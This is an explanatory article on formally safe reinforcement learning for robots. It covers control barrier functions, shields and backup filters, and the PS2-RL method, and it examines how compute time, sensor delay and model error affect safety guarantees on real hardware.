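# Can formally safe reinforcement learning with sub-millisecond safety filters work on real robots?

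## What a safety filter guarantees and how fast a robot needs it

A safety filter sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each command just before execution and changes or replaces any that could lead to a forbidden state, such as a collision. Filters appeal to people who train robots by reinforcement learning because the learned controller is a neural network that nobody can verify line by line, while the filter is often simple enough to prove things about. Some filters come with a formal guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that the robot never enters a forbidden state as long as the stated assumptions hold. The fastest of these now check a command in less than a millisecond. But their perfect safety records come mostly from simulators in which the filter's equations of motion match the simulated robot exactly, and how safe they are on real robots is an open question.

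Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Over many episodes, the learner settles on a policy, which is a rule that turns what the robot senses into a command and is tuned to collect as much reward as possible on average. For walking robots, this training now happens mostly in simulation. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes training networks of fewer than ten million parameters on thousands of hours of simulated experience.

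The obvious way to make such a policy careful is to subtract reward whenever it does something dangerous. This helps, but the penalty only affects the average reward. A policy that crashes once in a thousand runs can outscore one that never crashes if taking the risk makes it fast enough in the other 999, and nothing in the training checks the particular command that the robot is about to execute. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview in Communications of the ACM, also notes that an agent acting on its best knowledge may still choose an unsafe action. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) tests policies trained with penalties on a simulated vehicle whose reference path deliberately leaves its lane. With a light penalty, the vehicle stayed in its lane in 1.8% of 10,000 test episodes. A heavy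 penalty raised that to 100%, but the vehicle followed the path badly. On a simulated quadrotor flying under a ceiling, the heavy penalty reached 99.9%, but this is a measured frequency and doesn't guarantee that the next command is safe.

### Why being clear of the obstacle is not enough

The safe set contains every state that the designer permits, for instance all positions outside every obstacle. A state includes everything needed to predict the robot's motion, so it covers speed as well as position. A filter has to do more than refuse commands that would immediately take the robot out of this set. *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), illustrates this with a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

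Suppose a robot rolls toward a wall at v = 2 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most a = 2 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 1 m to stop. At 0.8 m from the wall, it is still inside the safe set because it touches nothing, but no command can prevent a collision. Even under full braking, it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. A safety filter therefore has to intervene before the robot gets this close.

The filter therefore needs a control-invariant set, a set of states from which the robot always has a permitted command that keeps it in the set. For the braking robot, these are the states whose distance d to the wall is at least v²/(2a), because from any of them it can stop in time without leaving the set. If the control-invariant set lies wholly inside the safe set, the filter can keep the robot safe indefinitely by checking at each step that the next state stays in the control-invariant set.

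Finding some control-invariant set is easy. A robot that stands still among fixed obstacles has one already, and will never get any work done. The hard part is finding a large one, because every state outside it is a state that the filter denies to the policy. (The vocabulary varies between papers. Hsu and colleagues reserve "safe set" for a control-invariant set that contains no failures and use "constraint set" for the merely permitted states, while Yun and colleagues use "safe set" in the sense above.)

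### The barrier condition and the quadratic program

A control barrier function (CBF) represents a control-invariant set as a scalar function h of the state x that is non-negative on the set and negative outside it. For the braking robot, a natural choice is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance that would remain after an emergency stop.

Most of this literature writes the robot's motion as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Here u is the command, f(x) is how the state drifts when the command is zero, and g(x) is how strongly the command pushes on each part of the state. The filter then accepts a command only if

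$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha(h(x))\ \ge\ 0.$$

The first term is the rate at which h would change if the robot executed u. The function α is strictly increasing with α(0) = 0, and in practice it is often a constant times h. The margin h may shrink, but the maximum rate falls as h gets smaller and is zero when h is zero. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states the underlying theorem compactly. If every state has at least one permitted command that satisfies the inequality, then a filter that enforces it makes the set forward-invariant, so a robot that starts inside never leaves.

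With α(h) = h, the condition for the braking robot is u ≤ a(h/v − 1), where u is its acceleration toward the wall. At 2 m/s and 5 m from the wall, the robot may use any acceleration its motors can produce. At 3 m it may hold its speed but not increase it. At 1.5 m it must brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder, and at 1 m it must brake fully. The filter intervenes gradually, which is much of the appeal of barrier functions over a switch that applies full braking at the last moment.

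If h were the plain distance d instead, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain the command, because a brake changes the speed first and the position only later. The inequality would then hold or fail whatever the command is, and the filter would have nothing to adjust. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, states the general requirement that h have "relative degree one", which means that the command must appear in its first derivative. Researchers have developed higher-order versions of the condition for functions that lack this property.

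Usually many commands satisfy the inequality, and the filter picks the one closest to the policy's own:

$$\min_{u\in U}\ \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to the condition above,}$$

where U contains the commands that the actuators can deliver. A command that already satisfies the condition passes through unchanged. Because the objective is quadratic and the condition is linear in u, this is a quadratic program (QP), a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) is an early full treatment of the approach.

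With only one condition and no actuator limits, a short formula gives the smallest sufficient correction, so the filter doesn't need a solver. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) uses this formula for a walking robot. Its filter first merges 2,400 conditions on future clearance from obstacles, and a few others, into one slightly pessimistic condition. The correction step took about 0.1 ms, against 28 ms for a QP that kept the conditions separate. Including the remaining work, most of which was preparing the conditions, the totals were 2.5 ms and 30.5 ms.

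A QP can also have no solution when safety conditions and actuator limits conflict. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. A CBF that is valid under the robot's actual limits rules out infeasibility by definition, but according to Hsu and colleagues, existing methods for finding one work only for restricted classes of system and scale poorly to complex robots.

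### Other ways to build a filter

When the world can be modelled with a finite number of states and discrete time steps, computer scientists build the filter as a shield. Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone on a grid, where some cells contain buildings and wind may push the drone off course. The algorithm first marks the building cells as unsafe. It then marks every cell from which the wind could carry the drone into a marked cell whatever the drone does, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked cells form a control-invariant set, and the shield blocks every action that might take the drone out of it. The computation grows linearly with the size of the model, and researchers have built shields for models with billions of states, though a realistic robot can require more. If guarding against the worst case is too strict, a probabilistic shield permits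 actions whose risk stays under a threshold. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone with a zero threshold over 20 steps learned to fly around a building, while one with a 3% or 5% threshold learned to fly through the gap between two buildings.

Backup filters avoid computing the set in advance. The designer supplies a backup policy, a fixed recovery behaviour such as braking, and a small region where the robot can remain safely, such as standing still. The simplest version, model predictive shielding, simulates one step of the learned policy followed by the backup. If the simulated path stays clear and ends in the region, the command passes. If not, the robot executes the backup, which the previous check has already shown to work. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares this with two related methods, one that searches for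 the latest safe moment to switch and one that turns the simulated recovery into constraints for a QP. The paper also explains why these filters can be too cautious. They check the recovery manoeuvre rather than what the learned policy would have done next, so they can overrule a policy that would not have crashed. Predictive filters go further by optimising a short plan at every step. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) uses one to adjust the planned foot contacts of a real four-legged robot in clutter, and reports large reductions in violations rather than zero violations.

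Reachability checks account for uncertainty from the start. The reachable set contains every state the robot could be in at a particular time, given bounds on disturbances and errors. A forward check computes this set under the recovery behaviour and passes a command only if the whole set avoids every obstacle and ends somewhere safe. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead works backward from the failure states, treating the disturbance as an opponent in a game, and yields the largest control-invariant set. Its computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the limit at about six state variables, and the quadrotor that Yun and colleagues simulate has ten.

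### What the guarantee is relative to

All of these proofs are about a model, whether that is the functions f and g, the grid and its wind, or the bound on the disturbance. Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". For example, they say, a shield can ensure that the drone never reaches a state marked "collision", but not that the vision system classifies an object correctly. The filter doesn't protect against hazards that the model leaves out.

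Hsu and colleagues answer the complaint that formal methods promise an impossible "absolute safety" by describing a guarantee as a list of conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not occur. Someone then has to check whether the robot meets those conditions. The proof by Yun and colleagues assumes known, deterministic dynamics. Cinun and Hu's theorem covers a robot that is little more than a position and a heading on a flat floor, with velocities that respond to commands in a simple way and a filter that acts continuously. Their simulated robot has four legs, a laser scanner (LiDAR) with a range of 5 m, and a filter that runs ten times a second. On maps like those in training, 0.3% of its episodes ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall. On the least familiar maps, 38.6% did, even with the filter on. These failures don't disprove the theorem, because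 it describes a simpler robot than the simulated one, and a physical robot would differ from it even more.

Frey and colleagues consider certifying the safety of legged robots' control policies an open problem. One difficulty they name is defining safe states when the robot can observe only part of its situation.

### How fast a filter has to be

How fast a filter must run depends on where it sits in the robot's stack of controllers. Slow controllers at the top choose where to go, and fast ones at the bottom drive the motors. Frey and colleagues give typical rates of under 30 Hz (decisions per second) for navigation, 50 to 200 Hz for walking and 200 to 1,000 Hz for the actuators. On Cinun and Hu's Unitree Go2, a 10 Hz navigation policy sends velocity commands to a 50 Hz walking policy. The humanoid in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) runs its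 policy at 50 Hz over a 500 Hz motor interface. On the Franka arm in *Tune to Learn* (2026), a 50 Hz policy sets target positions for the joints, and a 1,000 Hz loop turns them into torques.

Dividing some measured filter times by the time available at each level gives a rough idea of who needs what.

| Level | Time between commands | Yun and colleagues, quadrotor: 0.62 ms | Cinun and Hu: 2.5 ms | Cinun and Hu's separate-condition QP: 30.5 ms |
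|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 10 Hz | 100 ms | 0.6% | 2.5% | 31% |
| Walking, 50 Hz | 20 ms | 3% | 12.5% | too slow |
| Joint control, 1,000 Hz | 1 ms | 62% | too slow | too slow |

The comparison is loose because the filters solve different problems and ran on different graphics processors, an NVIDIA V100 and an RTX 4090. A small robot's onboard computer may well be slower than either. Still, at 10 Hz a 2.5 ms filter is fast enough, and going below a millisecond gains almost nothing. The extra speed matters in joint control and in training, where the filter runs millions of times. For a batch of 100 states, Cinun and Hu's filter still took 2.5 ms, while the QP with separate conditions took 2.5 seconds.

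"Sub-millisecond" refers to compute time, which is how long the filter takes to decide once it has its inputs. This differs from the sampling period, which is the interval between decisions, and from end-to-end latency, which is the time from a physical event to the actuator's response and includes sensing, estimation and communication as well as computing. Yun and colleagues call their 0.34 to 0.82 ms "latency", but they measured from the arrival of the state to the output of the command, on a graphics processor after warm-up. The simulator supplied the state, so the figures include no sensor or motor delay.

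A digital controller holds each command until the next one and checks nothing in between, so Yun and colleagues' guarantee covers the motion between decisions only if the control rate is high enough.

On hardware, other delays can be far larger than the compute time. The humanoid in *FAITH* (2026) runs a learned filter at 50 Hz, but its LiDAR scans arrive at 10 Hz and the software holds each one until the next. A decision can therefore rest on obstacle positions almost 100 ms old, even before counting the time to process the scan. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) models a low-cost four-legged robot with a delay of five control steps at 25 Hz, or 200 ms, which is more than 300 times the 0.62 ms in the table. Good equipment can make the delay much shorter. *Mind the Phase* (2026) reports an end-to-end latency of 2 to 5 ms for a Boston Dynamics Spot robot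 controlled by a desktop computer over a cable. However, that system computes a new action only about every 18 ms, several times its latency, and its data describe the robot's own joint and body motion, which is much quicker to obtain than the position of an obstacle.

At 2 m/s, the braking robot covers 40 cm during a 200 ms delay. If the filter's latest reading puts the wall 1.5 m away, the wall is actually 1.1 m away, and the margin h is 0.1 m, not the 0.5 m the filter computes. The filter therefore sets braking at 1.5 m/s² when the condition requires 1.9 m/s². A designer who has a bound on the delay can build in extra distance to cover it. Cutting the filter's compute time from 2.5 ms to 0.62 ms recovers less than 4 mm of the 40 cm.

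## PS2-RL: a filter proved safe and tested only in simulation

The 0.62 ms quadrotor filter comes from PS2-RL ("Provably Safe, yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning"), which Yun and colleagues at MIT published in June 2026. PS2-RL uses a backup filter with a learned recovery manoeuvre. The designer proves safety only for a small region around a steady state, such as hovering, and a neural network learns to steer the robot back to that region from as many states as possible. At every control step, the filter simulates the recovery from the current state and uses the simulated path to limit the next command. A second network learns the task under those limits. PS2-RL had no safety violations on two simulated tasks. Yun and colleagues have not tried it on a robot, although other groups have run backup filters on a racing drone and a walking robot.

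### Growing a small invariant set into a large one

PS2-RL builds on a construction that is several years older. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) presents it as a way to avoid the hardest step in designing a barrier function, which is finding a large control-invariant set.

The small region where the backup policy can hold the robot indefinitely is the base set B, which lies inside the safe set S. The designer also picks a horizon T, usually a second or two. The larger set contains every state from which the backup policy stays in S for the next T seconds and is in B at the end:

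$$C_T=\{x:\ \Phi(x,t)\in S\ \text{for all}\ t\in[0,T],\ \text{and}\ \Phi(x,T)\in B\}.$$

Here Φ(x,t) is the state that the robot reaches after following the backup policy for t seconds from x.

C_T is control-invariant because the backup policy keeps the robot inside it. Suppose the robot is in C_T and follows the backup policy for a moment. The rest of the path is still clear, and the extra moment at the end falls inside B, because the robot never leaves B under the backup policy. So the robot is still in C_T, and the same argument applies at the next moment.

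For the braking robot, B is the set of states where it is stationary, and the backup policy is full braking. The simulated path ends v²/(2a) closer to the wall, so the smallest clearance along it is d − v²/(2a), which is the barrier function h from before. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s², it can stop within half a second only from 1 m/s or less, so a filter with a half-second horizon would forbid any higher speed, even in an empty field. A longer horizon enlarges C_T but requires a longer simulation.

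While the robot runs, the filter needs only the one simulated path that starts where the robot is now.

### Why the recovery policy needs no certificate

The size of C_T depends on how good the backup policy is, and an overly cautious one can keep the robot from finishing its task. In a simulated hallway with a moving obstacle, Kim and colleagues tested a backup CBF whose recovery manoeuvre was to drive into a side pocket. The robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. Yun and colleagues therefore split the backup policy in two. A simple controller with a proof takes over inside B, and a neural network steers everywhere else.

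The proved part is standard control theory. Near an equilibrium, a robot's equations of motion are almost linear, and a linear feedback controller can usually bring the state back to the equilibrium. The base set is an ellipsoid around that equilibrium. It must be small enough that it fits inside the safe set, the controller's commands stay within the actuator limits, and the neglected nonlinear effects are too weak to push the state outward. Yun and colleagues prove that such an ellipsoid always exists if the linearised system is stabilisable and the equilibrium is strictly inside both the safe set and the actuator limits. For the ellipsoids in their experiments, they calculate the first two size limits but give no figure for the third. The quadrotor's base set surrounds a hover at 2 m and reaches up to 2.49 m, under a ceiling at 3 m. The lane-keeping vehicle's base set extends only 0.21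 m to either side of the lane's centre, although the lane edges are 1.8 m from the centre.

The network outside the base set learns by reinforcement learning. A run that reaches B after N control steps without leaving the safe set scores β^N, where β is slightly below one, and every other run scores zero. With β = 0.92, the value used for the vehicle, a run scores 0.43 if it arrives after 10 steps and 0.19 if it arrives after 20, so the network learns to arrive safely and then to arrive quickly. Training begins close to the base set and moves outward as the success rate rises.

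Nobody has to verify this network, because the filter runs it forward from the robot's actual state and builds its limits from the resulting path. If the network has learned nothing useful about some region of the state space, the simulated path from there leaves the safe set or misses the base set, so that region isn't part of C_T. A bad network makes C_T smaller and restricts the robot more, but C_T is still invariant. The only thing the proof assumes about the network is that a robot following it would trace the simulated path, which is in doubt on a physical robot.

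The learned recovery enlarged the set. With a one-second horizon, it brought the vehicle back from 33% of the states on a fine grid over the safe region, compared with 23% for a hand-designed controller. For the quadrotor, it succeeded from 84% of test states drawn from around the planned manoeuvre, compared with 60% for a hand-designed controller. The gap was widest just below the ceiling, where the rates were 69.3% and 35.5%. Yun and colleagues also trained a version for the vehicle with a three-second horizon and compared it with the largest possible invariant set, computed by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. At 5 m/s, it covered 98.18% of that set.

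### From a simulated path to limits on the command

The filter samples the simulated path at regular intervals. For each sampled point x_t = Φ(x,t), it imposes a barrier condition on the command u that the robot is about to execute:

$$\nabla h_S(x_t)\cdot\big[\Psi_t\,(f(x)+g(x)u)-f_b(x_t)\big]+\alpha(h_S(x_t))\ \ge\ 0.$$

The function h_S is non-negative on the safe set. It could be, for instance, the distance left below the ceiling. The matrix Ψ_t describes how a small change in the present state shifts the predicted state t seconds ahead, and f_b is the robot's motion under the backup policy. The bracket is therefore the rate at which the command u would change the state predicted for a fixed clock time. A command may move the prediction toward the ceiling as long as the predicted margin doesn't shrink too fast. One further condition keeps the final point of the path inside the base set.

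If u is the backup policy's own command, the robot moves along the predicted path. The prediction for any given clock time then stays the same, so the bracket is zero and the condition reduces to α(h_S(x_t)) ≥ 0, which holds because the path is clear. The final condition also holds if the designer picks a steep enough α. The backup command then satisfies every condition, so the quadratic program always has a solution within C_T, even with limited actuators. This removes the infeasibility problem of ordinary barrier filters.

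The simulation also solves the relative-degree problem, because the conditions concern later positions, and braking now affects the position half a second later. Chen and colleagues prove this for any system that satisfies a mild controllability condition. So the designer can state the rule as "stay below 3 m", and the simulation will account for the stopping distance.

Once the filter has simulated the path, everything in the inequality except the command u is a known number. Each condition is therefore affine in u (a weighted sum of its components plus a constant), so the filter can still use the usual QP. The vehicle's one-second path has 21 points with four limits at each (two lane edges and two heading angles). With the final condition and the actuator limits, the vehicle has 89 inequalities, and the quadrotor has 110.

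Yun and colleagues use this QP as the last layer of the task network. Their solver is differentiable, so it computes both the corrected command and how much that command would change with a small change in the network's proposal. The training algorithm can then adjust the network based on the commands the robot actually executes. A network trained without the filter learns to rely on commands that the filter will later override.

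### What the theorem assumes

The safety theorem holds for any task network, trained or not. If the robot starts in C_T, the filtered policy keeps every sampled state inside the safe set and every command within the actuator limits. If the control rate is also high enough, the motion between samples stays safe. These guarantees depend on several conditions.

The filter requires exact f and g, deterministic motion, and a command that enters the equations linearly (the "control-affine" form). A gust of wind or a wrong estimate of the robot's mass breaks the assumption of an exact model, which the filter relies on for the whole path, up to two seconds in the main experiments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the backup approach "is not good at handling malicious disturbance". In their example of two aircraft avoiding each other, they assume that the other aircraft keeps flying straight.

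The theorem also assumes that the filter knows the exact current state and that its command takes effect at that same instant, with no delay from sensors, computing or motors.

Yun and colleagues draw starting states at random and discard those from which the simulated recovery fails, so every test begins inside C_T. The theorem does not cover a robot that starts outside C_T or is later pushed out of it. In either case, the robot's QP may have no solution.

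The remaining conditions concern the step from continuous mathematics to a digital controller. The vehicle's filter acts 20 times a second and the quadrotor's 50 times. Yun and colleagues cite general results that a fast enough rate suffices, but don't work out what rate these two systems need. The filter also checks the simulated path only at sampled points. Chen and colleagues note that a designer can bound the resulting error, but the inequalities in PS2-RL include no extra margin for it. The theorem also assumes that the solver enforces the constraints exactly, while the real solver stops at a small tolerance. The derivation requires the backup motion to be differentiable, which is questionable at the edge of the base set, where control may jump from the network to the linear controller.

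For these two tasks, the gaps between samples are probably harmless. The quadrotor's maximum downward acceleration, at full thrust while upside down, is about five times gravity. If it is at or below the ceiling at two samples 20 ms apart, it can rise at most about 2.5 mm above the ceiling between them. But the simulations could not test the assumptions about dynamics, state and delay, because the simulator was built to satisfy them.

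### The two simulated tasks

The lane-keeping test uses a vehicle with three state variables (lateral position, speed and heading) and nearly the same safe set as a benchmark in Chen and colleagues' paper. The vehicle is meant to follow a sine wave that swings 2.5 m to either side at 5 m/s for 20 seconds, but its lane ends at 1.8 m. The quadrotor has ten state variables and is meant to fly a vertical loop of 1.5 m radius with a full flip in about two seconds, but the top of the loop is half a metre above the ceiling. Both tasks are a fair way to stress the filter because they reward the policy for going where the filter blocks it.

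Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times with different random seeds and tested each trained policy on 1,000 episodes. The errors below are root-mean-square distances from the reference, averaged over the middle half of the ten runs. An episode counts as safe if no sampled state broke a constraint.

| Method | Vehicle: lateral error | Vehicle: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
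|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light penalty | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Heavy penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Self-adjusting penalty (SAC-Lagrangian) | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| Barrier filter without a backup policy (CBF-RL) | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
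| PS2-RL, hand-designed recovery | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned recovery | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

PS2-RL with the learned recovery is the only method that is both always safe and close to the reference. Some error is unavoidable because the reference leaves the safe set. Even a vehicle that followed the sine wave perfectly within the lane, and kept to the lane edge wherever the wave went beyond it, would have an error of about 0.35 m. The learned version held its speed less accurately than the hand-designed one (0.80 against 0.43 m/s), which Yun and colleagues attribute to a reward that gives lateral position much more weight than speed.

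The plain barrier filter was safe but nearly useless on the quadrotor. Its barrier condition depends on thrust alone, so the filter can't use rotation to avoid the ceiling, and a quadrotor mid-flip needs to rotate.

With model predictive shielding, the vehicle left the lane in 2.2% of episodes, by up to 0.67 m, even though the method had a longer recovery horizon than PS2-RL and an equally exact simulator. Yun and colleagues suspect the cause was rapid switching between the task policy and the recovery policy at the lane edge. The starting states may also have contributed. The experimenters screened them with PS2-RL's recovery policy, but the shield has its own recovery network, which may not be able to save the vehicle from all of them.

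The vehicle comparison may overstate the advantage of learned recovery, because the hand-designed version just applies the base set's linear controller everywhere. Chen and colleagues first tried a similar controller on their own lane-keeping benchmark and got a modest set. When they switched to a more aggressive controller that also stops the car, the set became almost identical to the largest possible one. A better hand-designed recovery might therefore close much of the gap between 0.97 m and 0.53 m. The quadrotor is better evidence for learning, because its hand-designed recovery was already a fairly elaborate flight controller.

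Yun and colleagues also added two walls, each 1 m from the centre of the loop, so that the reference broke three constraints. All 10,000 episodes were again safe, with a position error of 0.74 m. The walls required a new base set and retraining both networks, which took about 43 minutes for the recovery network and 14 hours for the task network. In this form, PS2-RL is therefore better suited to robots whose forbidden zones are known in advance than to robots that discover obstacles as they move.

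### Taking the filter away

Yun and colleagues tested where the safety comes from by switching off the final QP layer of the quadrotor policy with the best tracking. Safety fell from 100% to 0% across 1,000 episodes. On average, the quadrotor peaked 0.49 m above the ceiling, about as far as the reference loop does. Its tracking error also rose, from 0.50 m to 0.84 m. The task network had learned to propose commands that worked well after correction, not to avoid the ceiling itself.

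They also tried the reverse, adding the QP layer to a policy trained without any safety mechanism. This was safe in every episode, as the theorem predicts, but training through the layer reduced the position, velocity and attitude errors by 41% to 45% compared with adding it afterwards. Because the filter alone provides the safety, a robot using PS2-RL has to run the QP on board at every step, with a state estimate good enough to simulate from.

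### What the timings cover

On the V100, a decision took 0.34 ms for the vehicle, 0.62 ms for the quadrotor under a ceiling, and 0.82 ms for the quadrotor under a ceiling and between walls. These times include simulating the recovery, assembling the constraints and solving the QP, but not the simulator's own step or logging.

Each figure is a mean over the ten trained policies, with standard deviations of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 ms. Yun and colleagues don't give a batch size, but they describe the figure as the time from state to action per control step, which suggests one state at a time. A graphics processor can handle many states at once, and dividing the total time by the number of states would give a far smaller number than the wait for a single decision. They also give no maximum or percentile, and some decisions presumably take longer than others because the solver may take up to 30 iterations.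 A decision could take 30 times the average and still meet the 20 ms limit of a 50 Hz controller, but one that took twice the average would miss the 1 ms limit of a 1,000 Hz joint controller.

Earlier backup CBFs were much slower. Chen and colleagues' filter took 5 ms for a three-state car and 33 ms for a 16-state quadrotor model, and Kim and colleagues' filter averaged 10 ms and 28 ms on their two driving tasks. The machines and problems differ, but the QP has the same form in all three papers, so much of the speedup probably comes from running compiled code on a graphics processor.

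The cost grows slowly in most directions. With N + 1 points on the simulated path, n_S safety limits, n_B conditions on the base set and m command variables, the QP has

$$M=(N+1)\,n_S+n_B+2m$$

inequalities, and for a fixed m the work per solver iteration grows in proportion to M. Doubling the horizon roughly doubles the number of inequalities, and each new safety limit adds one per point. In practice the increase can be milder. The two walls raised the count from 110 to 312, and the decision time rose by only 32%.

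Computing the matrices Ψ_t takes on the order of n³ operations for each step of the path, where n is the number of state variables. This grows far more slowly than the exponential computation in Hamilton–Jacobi methods, but Yun and colleagues have tested no system with more than ten state variables. A four-legged robot with 12 joints has about 36, counting the body's own motion, so this part of the work would be nearly 50 times as large as for the ten-state quadrotor. The method also needs smooth dynamics, and the robot's velocity changes almost instantly when its feet strike the ground.

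### How much a filter has to know

Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics, constraints that depend on perception, and hardware experiments as future work. They defend assuming known dynamics by arguing that formal guarantees for a policy are "generally impossible" without prior knowledge of a system's dynamics. They are right that some knowledge is necessary, because no command is provably safe if a robot might respond to it in any way. But the knowledge doesn't have to be exact, and for many proofs a bound on the error is enough. Other researchers are already relaxing the assumptions of backup filters to allow for inexact knowledge. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) puts continually updated parameter estimates into the backup constraints, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) deals with errors in the estimated state.

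Yun and colleagues also suggest replacing the hand-written equations with a differentiable simulator, so that the method could be used on robots too complicated to model by hand. The constraints would then be first-order approximations, and the theorem would no longer apply directly. They propose adding extra margins or limiting how far the command may differ from the backup policy's, and leave the details to later work.

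Another approach is to learn the filter itself by trial and error and prove it safe afterwards. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for linear systems, where the next state is Ax + Bu. In a conventional predictive filter, the designer derives the constraints of the planning QP from A and B. Yin and colleagues keep the QP but use reinforcement learning to choose the numbers in its constraints, penalizing broken safety limits and needless changes to commands. About ten solver iterations per decision are enough. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, the filter needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, against 2.2 million for the conventional one, but they don't report running times.

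"Model-free" describes only the training. To certify the finished filter, Yin and colleagues solve a second optimisation problem, which searches for a state in the safe set and a proposed command that together would lead outside it. If no such pair exists, the filter keeps the system in the safe set from then on. Predicting where a command leads requires A and B, so certification needs the model. The certificate also assumes that the QP solver runs until it converges, which gives up some of the computation saved by stopping after ten iterations. Yin and colleagues report no certificate for the three filters they trained. Their evidence is zero violations in simulation, with 100 episodes per setting, and they too leave uncertain systems and real platforms to future work.

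In a simulated tracking task with the cart and pole, a noisy controller broke the safety limits in 23% of time steps without a filter and 68% with the conventional predictive filter. Yin and colleagues attribute the filter's failures to its short planning horizon. Its inexact model is an equally plausible cause, since the filter planned with linearised equations while the simulator used the full nonlinear ones.

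## How delay, sensor error and model error enter the guarantee

On a physical robot, the safety filter relies on an estimated state and an approximate model, and its commands take effect after a delay. If a designer can bound the delay and each error, they can usually make the filter strict enough to cover them, and the safety proof then holds as long as they stay within those bounds.

In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, Kolathaya and Ames (2018) describe earlier work with barrier filters in which small sensing errors took vehicles over the edges of narrow lanes, and delays in sensing and actuation led to collisions between flying robots. They write that the usual fix was to add a buffer, but that there was no theory for how large it should be.

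### What each error costs a braking robot

A wheeled robot moving toward a wall at 2 m/s needs v²/(2a) = 0.50 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², twice as hard as the robot in the earlier examples. Delay, sensor error and model error each add to this distance.

| Error | Calculation | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| The filter takes 0.8 ms to compute | 2 m/s × 0.0008 s | 1.6 mm |
| The scan of the wall is 100 ms old | 2 m/s × 0.1 s | 20 cm |
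| The range reading is 3 cm too long | | 3 cm |
| The brakes are 10% weaker than the model's | 2²/(2 × 3.6) − 0.50 m | 5.6 cm |

Together they raise the distance to 0.79 m, and the computation accounts for about half a percent of the increase.

The errors can also make each other worse. The table assumes that the robot holds its speed during the 100 ms. If it were accelerating at 4 m/s² and its speed reading were as old as the scan, it would now be moving at 2.4 m/s and would need more than a metre in total. In practice, wheel sensors report speed within milliseconds, so this matters mainly when a designer takes every measurement from the slowest sensor.

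Delay matters more when a robot rotates quickly. A drone that spins at 18 rad/s, nearly three turns a second, rotates by about one degree every millisecond. Its propellers push along its own vertical axis, so an error in its angle is an error in the direction of its thrust. After 20 ms, the drone has turned by about 21 degrees, and roughly 35% of its thrust points sideways relative to the thrust direction at the filter's last reading. After 100 ms, it has turned by more than a right angle. A few milliseconds of computing can therefore matter, but each millisecond of sensor or motor delay matters just as much.

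### Motion between checks

A digital filter holds each command until the next check, so a command that is safe when issued may become unsafe before then. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, therefore impose a slightly stricter safety condition at each check.

Let T be the time between checks, and suppose that while the robot holds a command, the rate of change of the margin h can fall by at most η per second. If the margin at the check is h₀ and its rate of change is r, then τ seconds later the margin is at least h₀ + rτ − ½ητ². The filter therefore requires

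$$r\ \ge\ -\frac{\gamma}{T}\,h_0+\frac{1}{2}\,\eta\,T,$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Substituting this into the previous expression shows that the margin is at least (1 − γτ/T)h₀ + ½ητ(T − τ), which is never negative during the period. Without the term ½ηT, the inequality is an ordinary barrier condition with α(h) = (γ/T)h. That term is the price of checking only now and then, and it grows with the period.

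For the braking robot, η is 8 m/s² if the robot can accelerate as hard as it can brake. With γ = 1, the filter stops the margin from shrinking once the robot is ½ηT² from the boundary. That distance is 1.6 mm at 50 checks a second and 4 cm at 10 checks a second. Sampling therefore requires only a small extra margin for this robot unless the filter is slow.

An older formula for the extra term used the top speed of the whole state and a worst case over the entire safe set, which made the term at least twice as large. A larger margin than necessary is still safe, but it can stop the robot from completing its task. Breeden and colleagues compared their conditions with the older one in simulation, on a wheeled vehicle avoiding an obstacle and on a spacecraft turning to a new orientation. Their conditions allowed tasks that the older one made impossible.

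*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) addresses the same gap for backup filters. Its filter computes every state the robot could reach within one period, under any command, and requires the backup conditions to hold for all of them. This is pessimistic, because the robot will execute only one command. But if the filter predicted the robot's motion from the actual command, the constraint would no longer be linear in that command, and the QP would lose its simple form.

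### Commands that take effect late

An input delay is the time between the filter's decision and the robot's response. A designer could cover it with extra distance, as in the table, but this wastes the information in the commands the filter has already sent.

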